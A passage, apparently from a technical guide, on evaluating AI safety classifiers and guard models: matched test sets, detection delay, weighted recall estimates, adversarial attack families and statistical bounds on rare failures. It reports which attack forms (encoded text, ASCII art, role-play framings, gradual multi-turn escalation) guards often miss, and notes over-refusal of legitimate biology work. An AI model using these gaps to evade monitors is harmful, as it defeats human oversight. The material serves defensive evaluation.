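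Evaluators also have to decide whether a failed attack counts as unsafe. According to *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026), some datasets count every attempted jailbreak and others only those that draw a harmful answer, and this choice can change what a score means. *PsychoPass* (2026) tested whether Llama Guard 4 could separate successful attacks from failed ones with the last two of six turns hidden. Its AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing, but a classifier that confidently flagged every attempt would also score about 0.5 on that task.

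### Matching unsafe conversations with harmless ones

The harmless conversations in a test should resemble the unsafe ones in everything but the harm. Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, an existing dataset, every unsafe conversation has three user turns and every safe one has a single turn, so a classifier could achieve a perfect AUC just by counting turns. Their own benchmark pairs 600 unsafe conversations with 600 harmless ones on matching topics. All have eight user turns, and the benchmark records the turn at which each attack begins.

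Even these twins are imperfect, because in a third of the benchmark the unsafe conversations gather facts about fictional people, while the harmless ones ask about historical figures such as Marie Curie. A simple score for how far a conversation drifted from its starting point got an AUC of exactly 0 on this part, meaning it ranked every harmless conversation as riskier than every unsafe one. Reversing the score would have separated the two groups perfectly, so a classifier could do well here without recognising any harm. Evaluators should try a few such simple scores on their own twins before relying on those twins.

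Harmless conversations written by a language model can be too easy to tell apart from attacks. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that calculates how a language model's parameters would shift if the model were trained to comply with a text, then compares that shift with the one for known unsafe prompts. The detector had an AUC of 0.98 at separating 537 human-written attacks from 183 synthetic chats on subjects like cooking and travel. Its AUC fell to 0.76 when the harmless examples were 2,000 WildChat conversations that matched the attacks in length.

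A threshold set on the synthetic chats flagged over 90% of the WildChat conversations. WildChat contains some real attacks, so a few of those flags may have been correct, but nowhere near all. The synthetic chats were also shorter, mostly two turns, so the detector had fewer chances to raise a false alarm on them.

### Scoring detection, delay and false alarms

Suppose the classifier gives a score $s_t$ after each turn, based on the conversation so far. It raises the alarm at turn

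$$\hat{t} = \min\{t : s_t \ge \tau\}$$

If the annotators place the onset of risk at turn $t^*$ and the alarm first sounds at turn $\hat{t}$, the delay is $\hat{t} - t^*$. Recall is the share of unsafe conversations in which the alarm sounds, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones in which it sounds at any turn.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers* aims for high accuracy with the smallest possible $\hat{t}$, which would reward an alarm at turn 1 of a conversation that becomes unsafe at turn 6. Measuring delay from the onset of risk avoids this, provided the evaluator counts earlier alarms separately. Mishra and colleagues describe their delay measure in one place as turns before the onset and in another as turns before the end of the conversation, so other researchers can't compare results with theirs.

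An average delay can also mislead, because it leaves out the conversations that the classifier missed. Suppose one classifier flags 50 of 100 unsafe conversations at the onset and misses the rest, so its mean delay is zero. Another flags the same 50 at the onset and the other 50 three turns later, so its mean delay is 1.5 turns, but it is clearly better. Reporting the share of conversations caught by the onset, within one turn, within three turns and by the end would show the difference.

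Overall recall also does not show how late in a conversation a classifier detects harm. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested small classifiers on 500 five-turn conversations that each ended with a known harmful request, copied word for word. One classifier caught 96% of them, but an attacker who stopped a turn earlier would have got past it in 71%. Another caught them all, typically by turn 2. That result is partly an artefact, according to the paper, because every conversation followed the same template and the classifier could recognise its wording.

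The system that Areias and colleagues tested had a recall of 92% and a false positive rate of 15%. Its median delay was zero turns and its mean delay was 1.9, so it was on time in most cases and very late in a few. Performance did not fall significantly in longer conversations, but only 163 conversations were safe, too few to rule out a moderate rise in false positives. The same system's false positive rates on two sets of single messages were 2% and 6%.

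Three quarters of those conversations were unsafe, a far higher share than in normal use. Stamatis and colleagues found suicide or self-harm content in 6 of 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations. At that 1% base rate, a classifier with 92% recall and a 15% false positive rate would have a precision of about 6%.

### Results for guard models and other classifiers

Sheoran and Hao (2026), in *MultiTurnPSB*, tested a language model prompted to classify the type of harm at each turn of medical conversations in which a simulated user kept pressing for unsafe advice. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% at turn 1 to 48.5% at turn 4, but it labelled only 1% to 7% of the messages harmless. Its later errors mostly confused one type of harm with another, which matters if the operator uses the type to choose a response.

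The low miss rate is less reassuring than it looks. This part of the test had no harmless conversations, and the same classifier flagged 45 of 100 safe single prompts. A classifier that flags so readily will miss little at any turn. (The safe prompts came from XSTest and resemble unsafe ones, so the rate on ordinary questions is probably lower.)

Mishra and colleagues tested small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard on whole conversations. Both had an AUC of about 1 on synthetic conversations. On 750 attacks written by people and 222 harmless chats, all with three user turns, Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997 while Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695. The attacks and the harmless chats came from different collections, so differences in topic or style may have helped the guards tell them apart. Testing only finished conversations also doesn't show how many turns a guard needs to detect the risk. An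 evaluator can measure this by running the guard after every turn.

Researchers have not settled how much conversation history a classifier should read. Sheta and colleagues tested a detector that did best against human-written attacks when it scored each user message separately, probably because harmless turns diluted the signal in longer windows. On 149 successful attacks in which another model escalated gradually, scoring messages separately gave an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. With longer windows, the detector tended to rank the attacks *below* ordinary chats. It reads only the user's messages, where little may look wrong until the model gives an unsafe answer. An exchange classifier also reads the model's replies, but in the Google DeepMind tests on conversations, no design kept false alarms low without missing many attacks.

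The evaluator should give the classifier the same history that it would get in deployment. *AgentDoG* (2026) could not do this for ShieldGemma, whose context window was too short for full records of AI agents at work. The researchers scored ShieldGemma turn by turn, while most other guards read the whole record, so its results are not directly comparable with theirs.

### Failures of the model and failures of the classifier

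OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) describes two separate problems. First, ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. It might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, then give an answer that goes against its training many messages later. Second, the system failed to block some content that it should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated the content's severity. OpenAI did not link the second problem to conversation length.

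The model and the classifier need different tests. An evaluator tests the model by having it answer in long conversations, and tests the classifier by running it on fixed conversations that include unsafe answers, whether or not the current model would give them. The two also need different fixes. OpenAI said it was tuning the classifier's thresholds, which wouldn't restore the model's training and could cause more false alarms.

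Developers' figures on long conversations mostly measure the model's responses rather than a classifier's performance. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of clearly risky single messages about suicide and self-harm, and in 86% of multi-turn scenarios. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 98.7% and 78%. The multi-turn test has extra criteria, such as whether Claude asks clarifying questions, so length may not explain the whole gap. These figures don't measure the separate classifier that shows users a banner with helplines.

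OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. For risk that emerges across separate conversations, OpenAI introduced safety summaries. These are short notes about earlier warning signs, and the system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses across conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

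OpenAI gives no starting rates, so these gains don't reveal how often the model still fails. If 50% is a relative gain, all of these are possible:

| Safe responses before | Safe responses after | Failures remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | 90% | 10% |

The starting rate can't have been above 67%, since a 50% gain would then take it past 100%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the starting rate can't have been above 50%. Either way, the earlier version failed at least a third of these suicide and self-harm tests, which OpenAI had designed to be difficult.

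Summaries can also carry mistakes into later conversations. OpenAI's summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. To test a classifier that uses summaries, an evaluator could put the same ambiguous second conversation after a worrying first conversation and after a harmless one. The classifier should flag the second conversation only when the first was worrying.

### Simulated users and real conversations

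On November 13, 2026, Anthropic published recommendations for safety evaluations. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that they include testing longer conversations, because people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, and checking AI graders against human experts. In the conversation tests, according to Business Standard, one AI model plays the user and reacts to the tested model's answers, and a single inappropriate response fails the whole conversation. In Anthropic's example, a user slowly presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative.

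Counting a whole conversation as failed after one bad answer makes sense when a single answer can cause harm, but it makes the failure rate depend on the conversation's length. A model with an independent 2% chance of failing at each turn would fail 2% of one-turn conversations and about 15% of eight-turn ones. Evaluators should therefore also report the failure rate per turn.

*CompanionSafe* (2026) uses a similar method for companion chatbots, with 1,300 new conversations at each of four lengths, from one to seven turns. The simulated user aims for an assigned type of harm, while the tested model sees only its character description and the dialogue. When the AI judge labels a conversation unsafe, it lists the turns that made it unsafe. Classifier evaluators could use these lists as draft labels for people to check.

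Simulated users who react also make comparisons harder, because each system ends up with different conversations. Areias and colleagues ran each conversation with and without the safety system, and kept the two versions identical until the system first confirmed a risk.

The model simulating a hostile user can also refuse to play the role. When Sheoran and Hao gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 this role, it refused in 7.9% of conversations at turn 2 and 53.9% at turn 4. Their software passed the refusals on as user messages. In a classifier test, many of the later turns would then contain harmless text labelled as attacks.

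Real conversations contain things that simulations miss, like the private code in the Ash example. Stamatis and colleagues had an AI judge read 20,000 Ash conversations four times each. It flagged 800 for possible suicide or self-harm risk, of which the safety classifier had caught 456. Clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed 80 that the classifier had missed. The classifier's recall on the flagged conversations was therefore at most 85%, which assumes that all 456 were correct. The paper emphasises the three missed cases in which the chatbot also didn't offer crisis resources. That number measures the whole system, so relying on it would hide how often the chatbot made up for the classifier's misses.

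The judge could also have missed cases. It caught all six that clinicians found in the random sample of 600, but with so few cases, its true recall could be as low as 54%.

The researchers removed identifying details from the conversations but still can't publish them for privacy reasons, so outsiders can't check the audit's labels or test another classifier on the same data. As with WildChat, the users had agreed to share their data and may not be typical. Anthropic tests Claude on real conversations that users shared through a feedback button, but the answers in them come from older models, so an exchange classifier would be tested on answers that the current model might not give.

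An operator can partly avoid this problem by running outsiders' classifiers on its private conversations and publishing only the counts. Evaluators can then use simulated conversations to test rare harms and controlled lengths, and the real ones to measure the false positive rate.

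## Collecting rare and adversarial test cases

A test set needs three kinds of rare case. The first is harms that seldom occur, such as requests for help making a biological weapon. The second is common harms in an unusual form, such as a threat written in Zulu or a request for malware in an encoded message. The third is adversarial inputs, which people write to get past the classifier. People copy attacks that work and drop those that don't, so the frequency of adversarial inputs depends partly on the classifier, and past traffic is a poor guide to future attacks.

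### Why random samples contain so few

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, give 1 in 1,000 as a typical share of violations among the posts that a platform's moderation has missed. To estimate a share $p$ to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, a random sample needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.2}\right)^2 \frac{1-p}{p}$$

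items. At 1 in 1,000, that is 96,000 items for people to label, of which about 96 will be violations. If one violation in fifty is in encoded text, the sample will contain about two of those.

### Where to find them

The written policy is the easiest place to start looking for test cases. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) wrote or collected 100 harmful prompts for each of 11 categories, three of which come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Having equal numbers of prompts in each category exposes gaps that an overall score hides. OpenAI's free moderation model flagged 74% of all harmful prompts but only 38% of those about manipulating people. But a list of categories doesn't help with harms that nobody listed or with unusual forms of the listed ones.

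Incident reports and user complaints can reveal harms missing from the policy. Few policy writers would have invented the case of the user who taught the Ash chatbot a private code for self-harm. But people report only what they notice and object to. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found that the amount of violating content people saw on Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. They note that some users don't report content they were looking for. Someone who asks a chatbot for harmful help and gets it has the same reason not to report it.

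Some harmful test cases need an expert to write and label them. For *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), 14 specialists wrote 107 biology tasks. In 46 of them, the hazard is in attached data, such as a protein sequence, and can be found only by analyzing that data. Expert writing is slow, so the sets are small, and they cover only the dangers the experts thought of.

Logged traffic contains wording from real users that experts might not invent. An evaluator can oversample inputs about a sensitive topic, or inputs that another model scores as risky. This finds many more unsafe inputs than random sampling for the same amount of labelling, but it can't find attacks that nobody has tried yet.

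Generating variants of existing prompts quickly fills empty cells in a coverage table. Waibl and colleagues turned 720 prompts into 6,406 by applying 13 attack techniques. For another set, they used a tool that combines techniques to make 9,069 prompts from only 11 requests. But the 8,233 harmful prompts in that set are variants of just ten requests, so they carry about as much information as 155 independent prompts.

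Generated text can also favour some classifiers. In an early run, a small Mistral model led by a wide margin with 97% detection on a test set partly written by another Mistral model. After the researchers had an unrelated model paraphrase the 380 synthetic prompts, the small Mistral model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed materially.

Red teaming is the only one of these sources in which people search for a particular classifier's weaknesses. They can find failures that no one would think of from reading policies or logs. But red-teamers tend to pursue whatever works, so they may find fifty versions of one weakness and miss others.

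### Turning an enriched sample back into an estimate

An enriched sample contains a larger share of unsafe items than real traffic does. It can still give an estimate for deployment if the evaluator knows the probability $\pi_i$ of drawing each input $i$. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the input is unsafe and 0 if not, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the classifier flagged it. Then

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{\sum_i y_i c_i / \pi_i}{\sum_i y_i / \pi_i}$$

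so an input drawn with a probability of 1 in 45 counts as 45 inputs.

Here is an invented example. A classifier flags 1,000 of a million inputs, and reviewers find that 575 of these are unsafe. A second model scores the 999,000 inputs that the classifier passed, and the reviewers read 4,000 of them, drawing most heavily on the high scores:

| Second model's score | Inputs passed | Reviewed | Found unsafe | Each stands for | Estimated unsafe |
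|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 4 | 800 |
| Medium | 45,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 45 | 450 |
| Low | 950,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 475 | 475 |
| All | 999,000 | 4,000 | 211 | | 1,725 |

The classifier caught 575 unsafe inputs and missed an estimated 1,725, so its recall is about 25%. Using the unweighted count of 211 misses would give 73%. A random sample of 4,000 passed inputs would have contained only about seven unsafe ones.

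The second model only affects which inputs the reviewers check. Poor scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as every input has some chance of being selected. The estimate is most sensitive to the low-score group, where the one unsafe item found represents 475 inputs. If the reviewers had found no unsafe items there, the estimated recall would have been 32%, and if they had found two, it would have been 21%.

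Labelling errors also distort the estimate most in the low-score group. A reviewer who wrongly marks 0.1% of safe inputs as unsafe would add, on average, two false cases to that group, and so 950 to the estimate of missed inputs. Low base rates cause this problem for labellers as well as classifiers. Dobi and colleagues, who use a language model to label their samples, calculate that if 0.1% of items are violations and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest, about half of the measured violations are false. When an estimate changes suddenly, Pinterest relabels the sample and has experts check the items that affect the result most. An evaluator should have a second person check every unsafe label in the low-score group.

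Pinterest has run its system daily for over a year. The system samples items in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score. In three policy areas, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. In a simulation, using the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which favours risky items much more strongly, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. This happened because a few unlikely draws then carried very large weights.

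Wei and colleagues tested a simpler version on 1.7 million news comments, using a keyword filter as the classifier. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. Depending on the settings, sampling separately from groups with different scores saved between none and half of the labels that random sampling needed for the same precision. They recommend making the groups equal in size and labeling a small pilot sample from each to decide how to divide the remaining labels among them.

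These methods don't work for hand-picked cases. The experts who wrote 46 dangerous biology tasks didn't draw them from traffic, so nobody knows how many real inputs each task represents, and cases the experts didn't think of couldn't be included. Weighting the results by each category's share of traffic corrects the mix of categories but not the choice of cases within them. An evaluator can report recall on such a set alongside the estimate from traffic, but shouldn't average the two.

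### Rare safe inputs

Safe inputs that are rare and look dangerous need their own part of the test set. For example, if legitimate biology research makes up 0.1% of a service's traffic and the classifier flags half of it, this adds only 0.05 percentage points to the overall false positive rate, but biologists could hardly use the service.

The 425 false alarms in the example above would be a ready supply of hard negatives. They include only one classifier's mistakes, so using them to compare it with other classifiers would be unfair. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes several public sets of hard negatives. PHTest consists of harmless requests that contain sensitive words, and ORFuzzSet came from an automated search for harmless prompts that several models refuse. Because the search selected for refusals, the false positive rate on ORFuzzSet will be far higher than in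 ordinary use.

LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tests six guard models on 73 tasks from *BioSecBench-Refusal*. LatchBio makes software for biologists, which gives it a commercial interest in classifiers that refuse less of their work, and its staff helped to create the benchmark. Of the 73 tasks, 40 are legitimate research and 33 conceal a hazard. Each guard judged each task three times, and the majority verdict counted. These are the results for four of them:

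| Guard | Concealed hazards flagged | Legitimate tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, at its strictest | 24% | over 50% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

LatchBio also gives Nemotron an overall accuracy of about 28%, but these rates imply 52%.

Five of the six guards flagged a task on a gene drive against malaria, and four flagged an Ebola diagnostic test. The guards often gave the wrong reason for a flag. Llama Guard 4 applied its weapons category 34 times to legitimate tasks and 3 times to concealed hazards. It flagged most of the concealed hazards as abuse of a code interpreter. Evaluators should record the reason as well as the verdict, because a guard that reacts to the presence of code will miss the same hazard described in prose.

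The test is harder than ordinary biology traffic would be. The experts wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid alarming words, while many of the legitimate ones name a dangerous disease, so a classifier that reacts to such words will tend to rate the legitimate tasks as more dangerous. The guards also had to process raw genetic sequences without tools to analyse them. LatchBio counts every flag on a legitimate task as a mistake, but Wintermute and colleagues say a service might reasonably refuse some of these tasks, depending on its users. With so few tasks, even the gap between Llama Guard 4's two rates could be due to chance.

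Large developers' closed systems had similar trouble. Wintermute and colleagues ran 16 combinations of model and agent software on the full benchmark. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones, mostly because the provider's filter blocked the request. Those that refused more hazardous tasks also tended to refuse more legitimate ones (correlation 0.91).

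Matching each harmful prompt with a harmless one makes this kind of test fairer, because it shows when a model is safe only because it refuses a lot. In Scale AI's *Fortress*, experts wrote 500 public adversarial prompts on weapons, terrorism and crime, and paired each with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. One might ask for a plan to repeat a crime and the other for a history of it. Each adversarial prompt has four to seven yes-or-no questions for judging whether an answer would help someone do harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low risk score of 13 out of 100 but refused 21% of the harmless prompts, while DeepSeek R1 refused 0.5% and had a risk score of 74.

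*Fortress* scores language models' answers, but an evaluator can run a classifier on the same pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. A pair should count as correct only if the classifier flags the harmful prompt and passes the harmless one. A classifier that flags everything then scores zero, and one that flags half of all prompts at random scores 25%.

If only the harmful prompt in a pair has an elaborate framing, a classifier could tell the two apart by style rather than by harm. *RefusalBench* (2026) avoids this with groups of three biology prompts that share the same framing and differ only in the biological target and its level of risk. Similarly, *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) tests prompts in English and Korean, with American and Korean settings, so that an evaluator can separate the effect of the language from that of the setting.

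### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack set gives every classifier the same prompts, which makes results easy to compare and repeat. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses the classifier's responses to revise the next attempt. Real attackers adapt, so a fixed set usually understates what a determined person could achieve. *BELLS-O* leaves out attacks optimised against a particular model, so its scores measure how well classifiers recognise known techniques rather than how well they resist someone who keeps trying.

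An adaptive test needs a stated effort budget: how many queries the attackers made, how long they worked, what skills they had, and whether they saw the classifier's scores or only its verdicts. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a blog post, cites a leaderboard of language models on which automated attacks eventually got a harmful response from every model for every behaviour tested, mostly in under 50 steps. All the models would have received the same pass-or-fail result, but evaluators can still compare them by the number of steps. Attackers who fail within their budget might have succeeded with a larger one.

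### Detecting the attack or detecting the harm

BELLS, the predecessor of *BELLS-O*, tested whether classifiers recognise harm both when it is stated directly and when it is embedded in an attack. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) used 990 direct prompts, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and over 5,000 adversarial versions. The adversarial versions used character-level changes to the text, fictional or role-play framings, or refinement by another language model. LLM Guard, an open-source system from ProtectAI, did well on some elaborate attacks but flagged none of the direct harmful prompts in nine of 11 categories. Six general-purpose models, asked simply whether a prompt was harmful, each flagged all 30 direct prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

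The LLM Guard component in the test looks for attacks, so its zeros mostly show that it can't replace a general safety classifier. It also raises false alarms. According to the blog post, such detectors flagged any question inside a familiar jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. The overall BELLS score leaves out harmless prompts inside attacks, so these false alarms don't lower it.

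*BELLS-O* adds those prompts and covers 33 systems from 17 developers. This table gives the share of harmful prompts that four systems flagged, followed by the share of harmless prompts that they flagged after the same transformation:

| Form of the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Lakera Guard | PIGuard | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded text | 94% / 0% | 75% / 58% | 80% / 79% | 0% / 0% |
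| Rarely supported language | 89% / 1% | 83% / 20% | 17% / 8% | 1% / 0% |
| Text drawn in characters | 12% / 0% | 43% / 44% | 90% / 88% | 0% / 0% |
| Role-play and similar framings | 95% / 19% | 99% / 94% | 91% / 94% | 69% / 62% |

PIGuard flags 91% of harmful requests in role-play framings and 94% of harmless ones, so it is detecting the framing. An operator who wants to block every attempted jailbreak, whatever it asks for, might accept that. Across all harmless prompts that resembled attacks, the median false positive rate was 50.4% for dedicated detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose models.

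BELLS had reported a lead for general-purpose models, but Waibl and colleagues did not find one on direct requests. Qwen3Guard came first in its strict setting, with 94.9% recall and no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts. *BELLS-O* excludes borderline prompts from this part of the test, which makes false alarms less likely. In the *LongGuard* test, one version of the same guard flagged 15.3% of safe 256-word texts.

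### Checking that a transformed request is still harmful

Transforming a request can destroy its meaning. If a garbled request stays in the test set as "harmful", the classifier is marked wrong for correctly passing nonsense. Waibl and colleagues audited their translations into rarely supported languages and dropped the 74 that still failed after five attempts. The remaining prompts may be the easiest to translate, so an evaluator should report how many failed.

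Someone who didn't transform the test cases should translate or decode a sample and compare it with the originals. It also helps to ask the protected model to translate or decode the same cases, to check whether it can read them. Text drawn as ASCII art had the lowest median detection rate in *BELLS-O*, 11.6%, but this is a serious gap only for services whose model can read such text.

### Holding out whole attack families

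A developer who trains a classifier on some encoded prompts and tests it on others learns little about how it handles a new kind of attack. Fomin's probes had the same problem when their training and test samples came from the same datasets. The remedy is again to keep at least one whole family of attacks out of training, threshold setting and every other design choice. The underlying requests should also be new, or the classifier may succeed by recognising a request from training rather than by handling the attack.

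Outside evaluators seldom know what a developer trained on, so they have to write new attacks. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public sets and 145 new ones, most of which disguise the request as business, research or customer service. Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. Young reports that all the guards did substantially worse on the new prompts and suggests that some may have been trained on the public ones.

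Those accuracies cover both harmful and harmless prompts, but about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard that rarely flags anything will therefore seem to get much worse on the new set. Comparing recall, calculated from Young's figures, leads to a different result. The recall ranges allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
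|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three strongest guards missed far more of the new prompts. The other two did about equally badly on both sets, although Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points.

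The new prompts are also more heavily disguised than many of the public ones, and some of their labels are debatable. One of Young's examples of social engineering is a customer who asks for a late refund because of a death in the family, which a general safety classifier has no obvious reason to flag. The fall in recall could come from unfamiliar wording, better disguises or disputed labels. An evaluator could separate the effects of wording and disguise by adding new requests in plain wording and old requests in new disguises. To address the disputed labels, people who didn't write the prompts could label them under the operator's own policy.

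## How many tests a claim about rare failures needs

A classifier that flags every unsafe item in a test has an observed false negative rate of zero. Its true rate is almost certainly higher, and the number of test items determines how much higher it could be. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms on safe items.

### When a test finds no failures

Let $p$ be the true failure rate. If the test items are an independent random sample of the inputs that the claim covers, the classifier gets each one right with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ of them right with probability

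$$(1-p)^n$$

The higher $p$ is, the less likely a clean result becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any $p$ at which a clean result would have less than a 5% chance. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, find the limit for small drug trials by setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $p$:

$$p_{\max} = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

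With $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 95% upper bound. After 520 tests without a failure it is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for small rates the bound is roughly $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. For 520 tests it gives 0.58%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for complications they haven't yet seen, provided they have more than 30 patients. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a claimed failure rate of one in a billion needs about three billion runs without a failure, so rates that low need methods other than counting failures.

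The 95% describes how often the method works. If the true rate were above 0.57%, fewer than 5% of such tests would show no failures. This doesn't make it 95% probable that the rate is below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on what the evaluator knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that different ways of expressing prior ignorance give conflicting answers. After 20 tests without a failure, for example, two standard choices give upper limits of about 13% and 9%. The paper recommends using whatever real information exists. Some exists for long inputs, since the guards in the *LongGuard* tests missed 77% of unsafe items on average at 32,768 words. An evaluator who knows this should want more than a few tests without a failure before believing that a new guard does better.

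A test can also appear clean because a failure was missed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before relying on its report of none. The same check applies when an AI grader decides whether an attack got through. If the grader detects only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 520 clean tests doubles to about 1.1%.

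### When a test finds a few failures

The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the calculation to any number of failures. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, describe its upper limit as the largest failure rate consistent with the result. For $k$ failures in $n$ tests, it is the value of $u$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i} = \alpha$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the true rate is $u$. When $k$ is zero, only $(1-u)^n$ remains. These are the smallest numbers of tests that keep the 95% upper bound at or below three levels:

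| Failures seen | Rate at most 10% | At most 5% | At most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

Accepting lower confidence saves some tests. For the 5% level, *CORE-RL* (2026) gives 45, 77, 105 and 132 tests at 90% confidence.

$n$ is the number of unsafe items when estimating recall and the number of safe items when estimating the false positive rate. In the Google DeepMind tests, the attention probe flagged two of about 61 safe conversations, so the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate for conversations is about 10%.

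Many papers calculate a simpler interval, the observed rate $\hat p$ plus or minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. With no failures, this interval has zero width, as if the test had proved that the classifier never fails. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated the simpler interval on small samples with high recall. It should have contained the true value 95% of the time but sometimes did so 60% of the time or less, while the Clopper–Pearson interval always did so at least 95% of the time.

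The table gives the minimum number of tests, which is enough only if the classifier misses nothing, and a good classifier will often miss something. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a classifier misses at most 10% of unsafe items, and its true miss rate is 5%. The classifier has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 tests without a miss. According to Priye and colleagues, the evaluator needs 179 tests to have an 80% chance of supporting the claim, and can then accept several misses.

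An evaluator has to choose the number of tests in advance. Suppose someone plans 299 tests to show a failure rate of at most 1%, sees one failure, and continues to 473 in the hope of seeing no more. Either number is correct alone, but using both gives a classifier with a true failure rate of 1% two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. A further extension to 628 tests raises it to 9.3%.

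Evaluators who want to check results as they arrive need a bound that holds whenever they stop testing. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive one for a related quantity, the probability that the next input will cause a *kind* of failure not yet seen in testing. That probability falls as testers find more kinds, and developers can use the procedure to determine when it has fallen below a chosen level. The guarantee requires test inputs drawn from the deployment distribution, or from a distribution whose relation to it the developer knows.

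### False certification

False certification happens when a test finds no failures although the true rate is above the accepted level. Its probability is again $(1-p)^n$. If an operator can accept a failure rate of 0.05% and the true rate is 0.1%, a test of 520 items will still come out clean 59% of the time. Kaur gives this probability for a range of rates and test sizes:

| True failure rate | 250 tests | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
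|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. That is almost always enough to find at least one failure if a classifier fails on 1% of inputs, but usually not enough if it fails on 0.01%.

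Kaur assumes these failure rates instead of measuring them, and they are rates at which language models give harmful answers. Safety classifiers mostly fail far more often. In the *LongGuard* tests, PolyGuard had the highest recall on 256-word texts but still missed 8.1% of the unsafe ones. At that rate, testing 36 unsafe items gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. The lower rows of the table matter for classifiers that perform much better than this, perhaps on one narrow type of harm.

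The number of tests also matters for false alarms, which developers aim to keep to around 0.1% of safe inputs. Showing that a classifier flags no more than 0.1% of safe inputs takes 2,995 tests without a false alarm. If each input is as long as the longest in the Google DeepMind tests, about 900,000 tokens, the classifier has to process about 2.7 billion tokens.

### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

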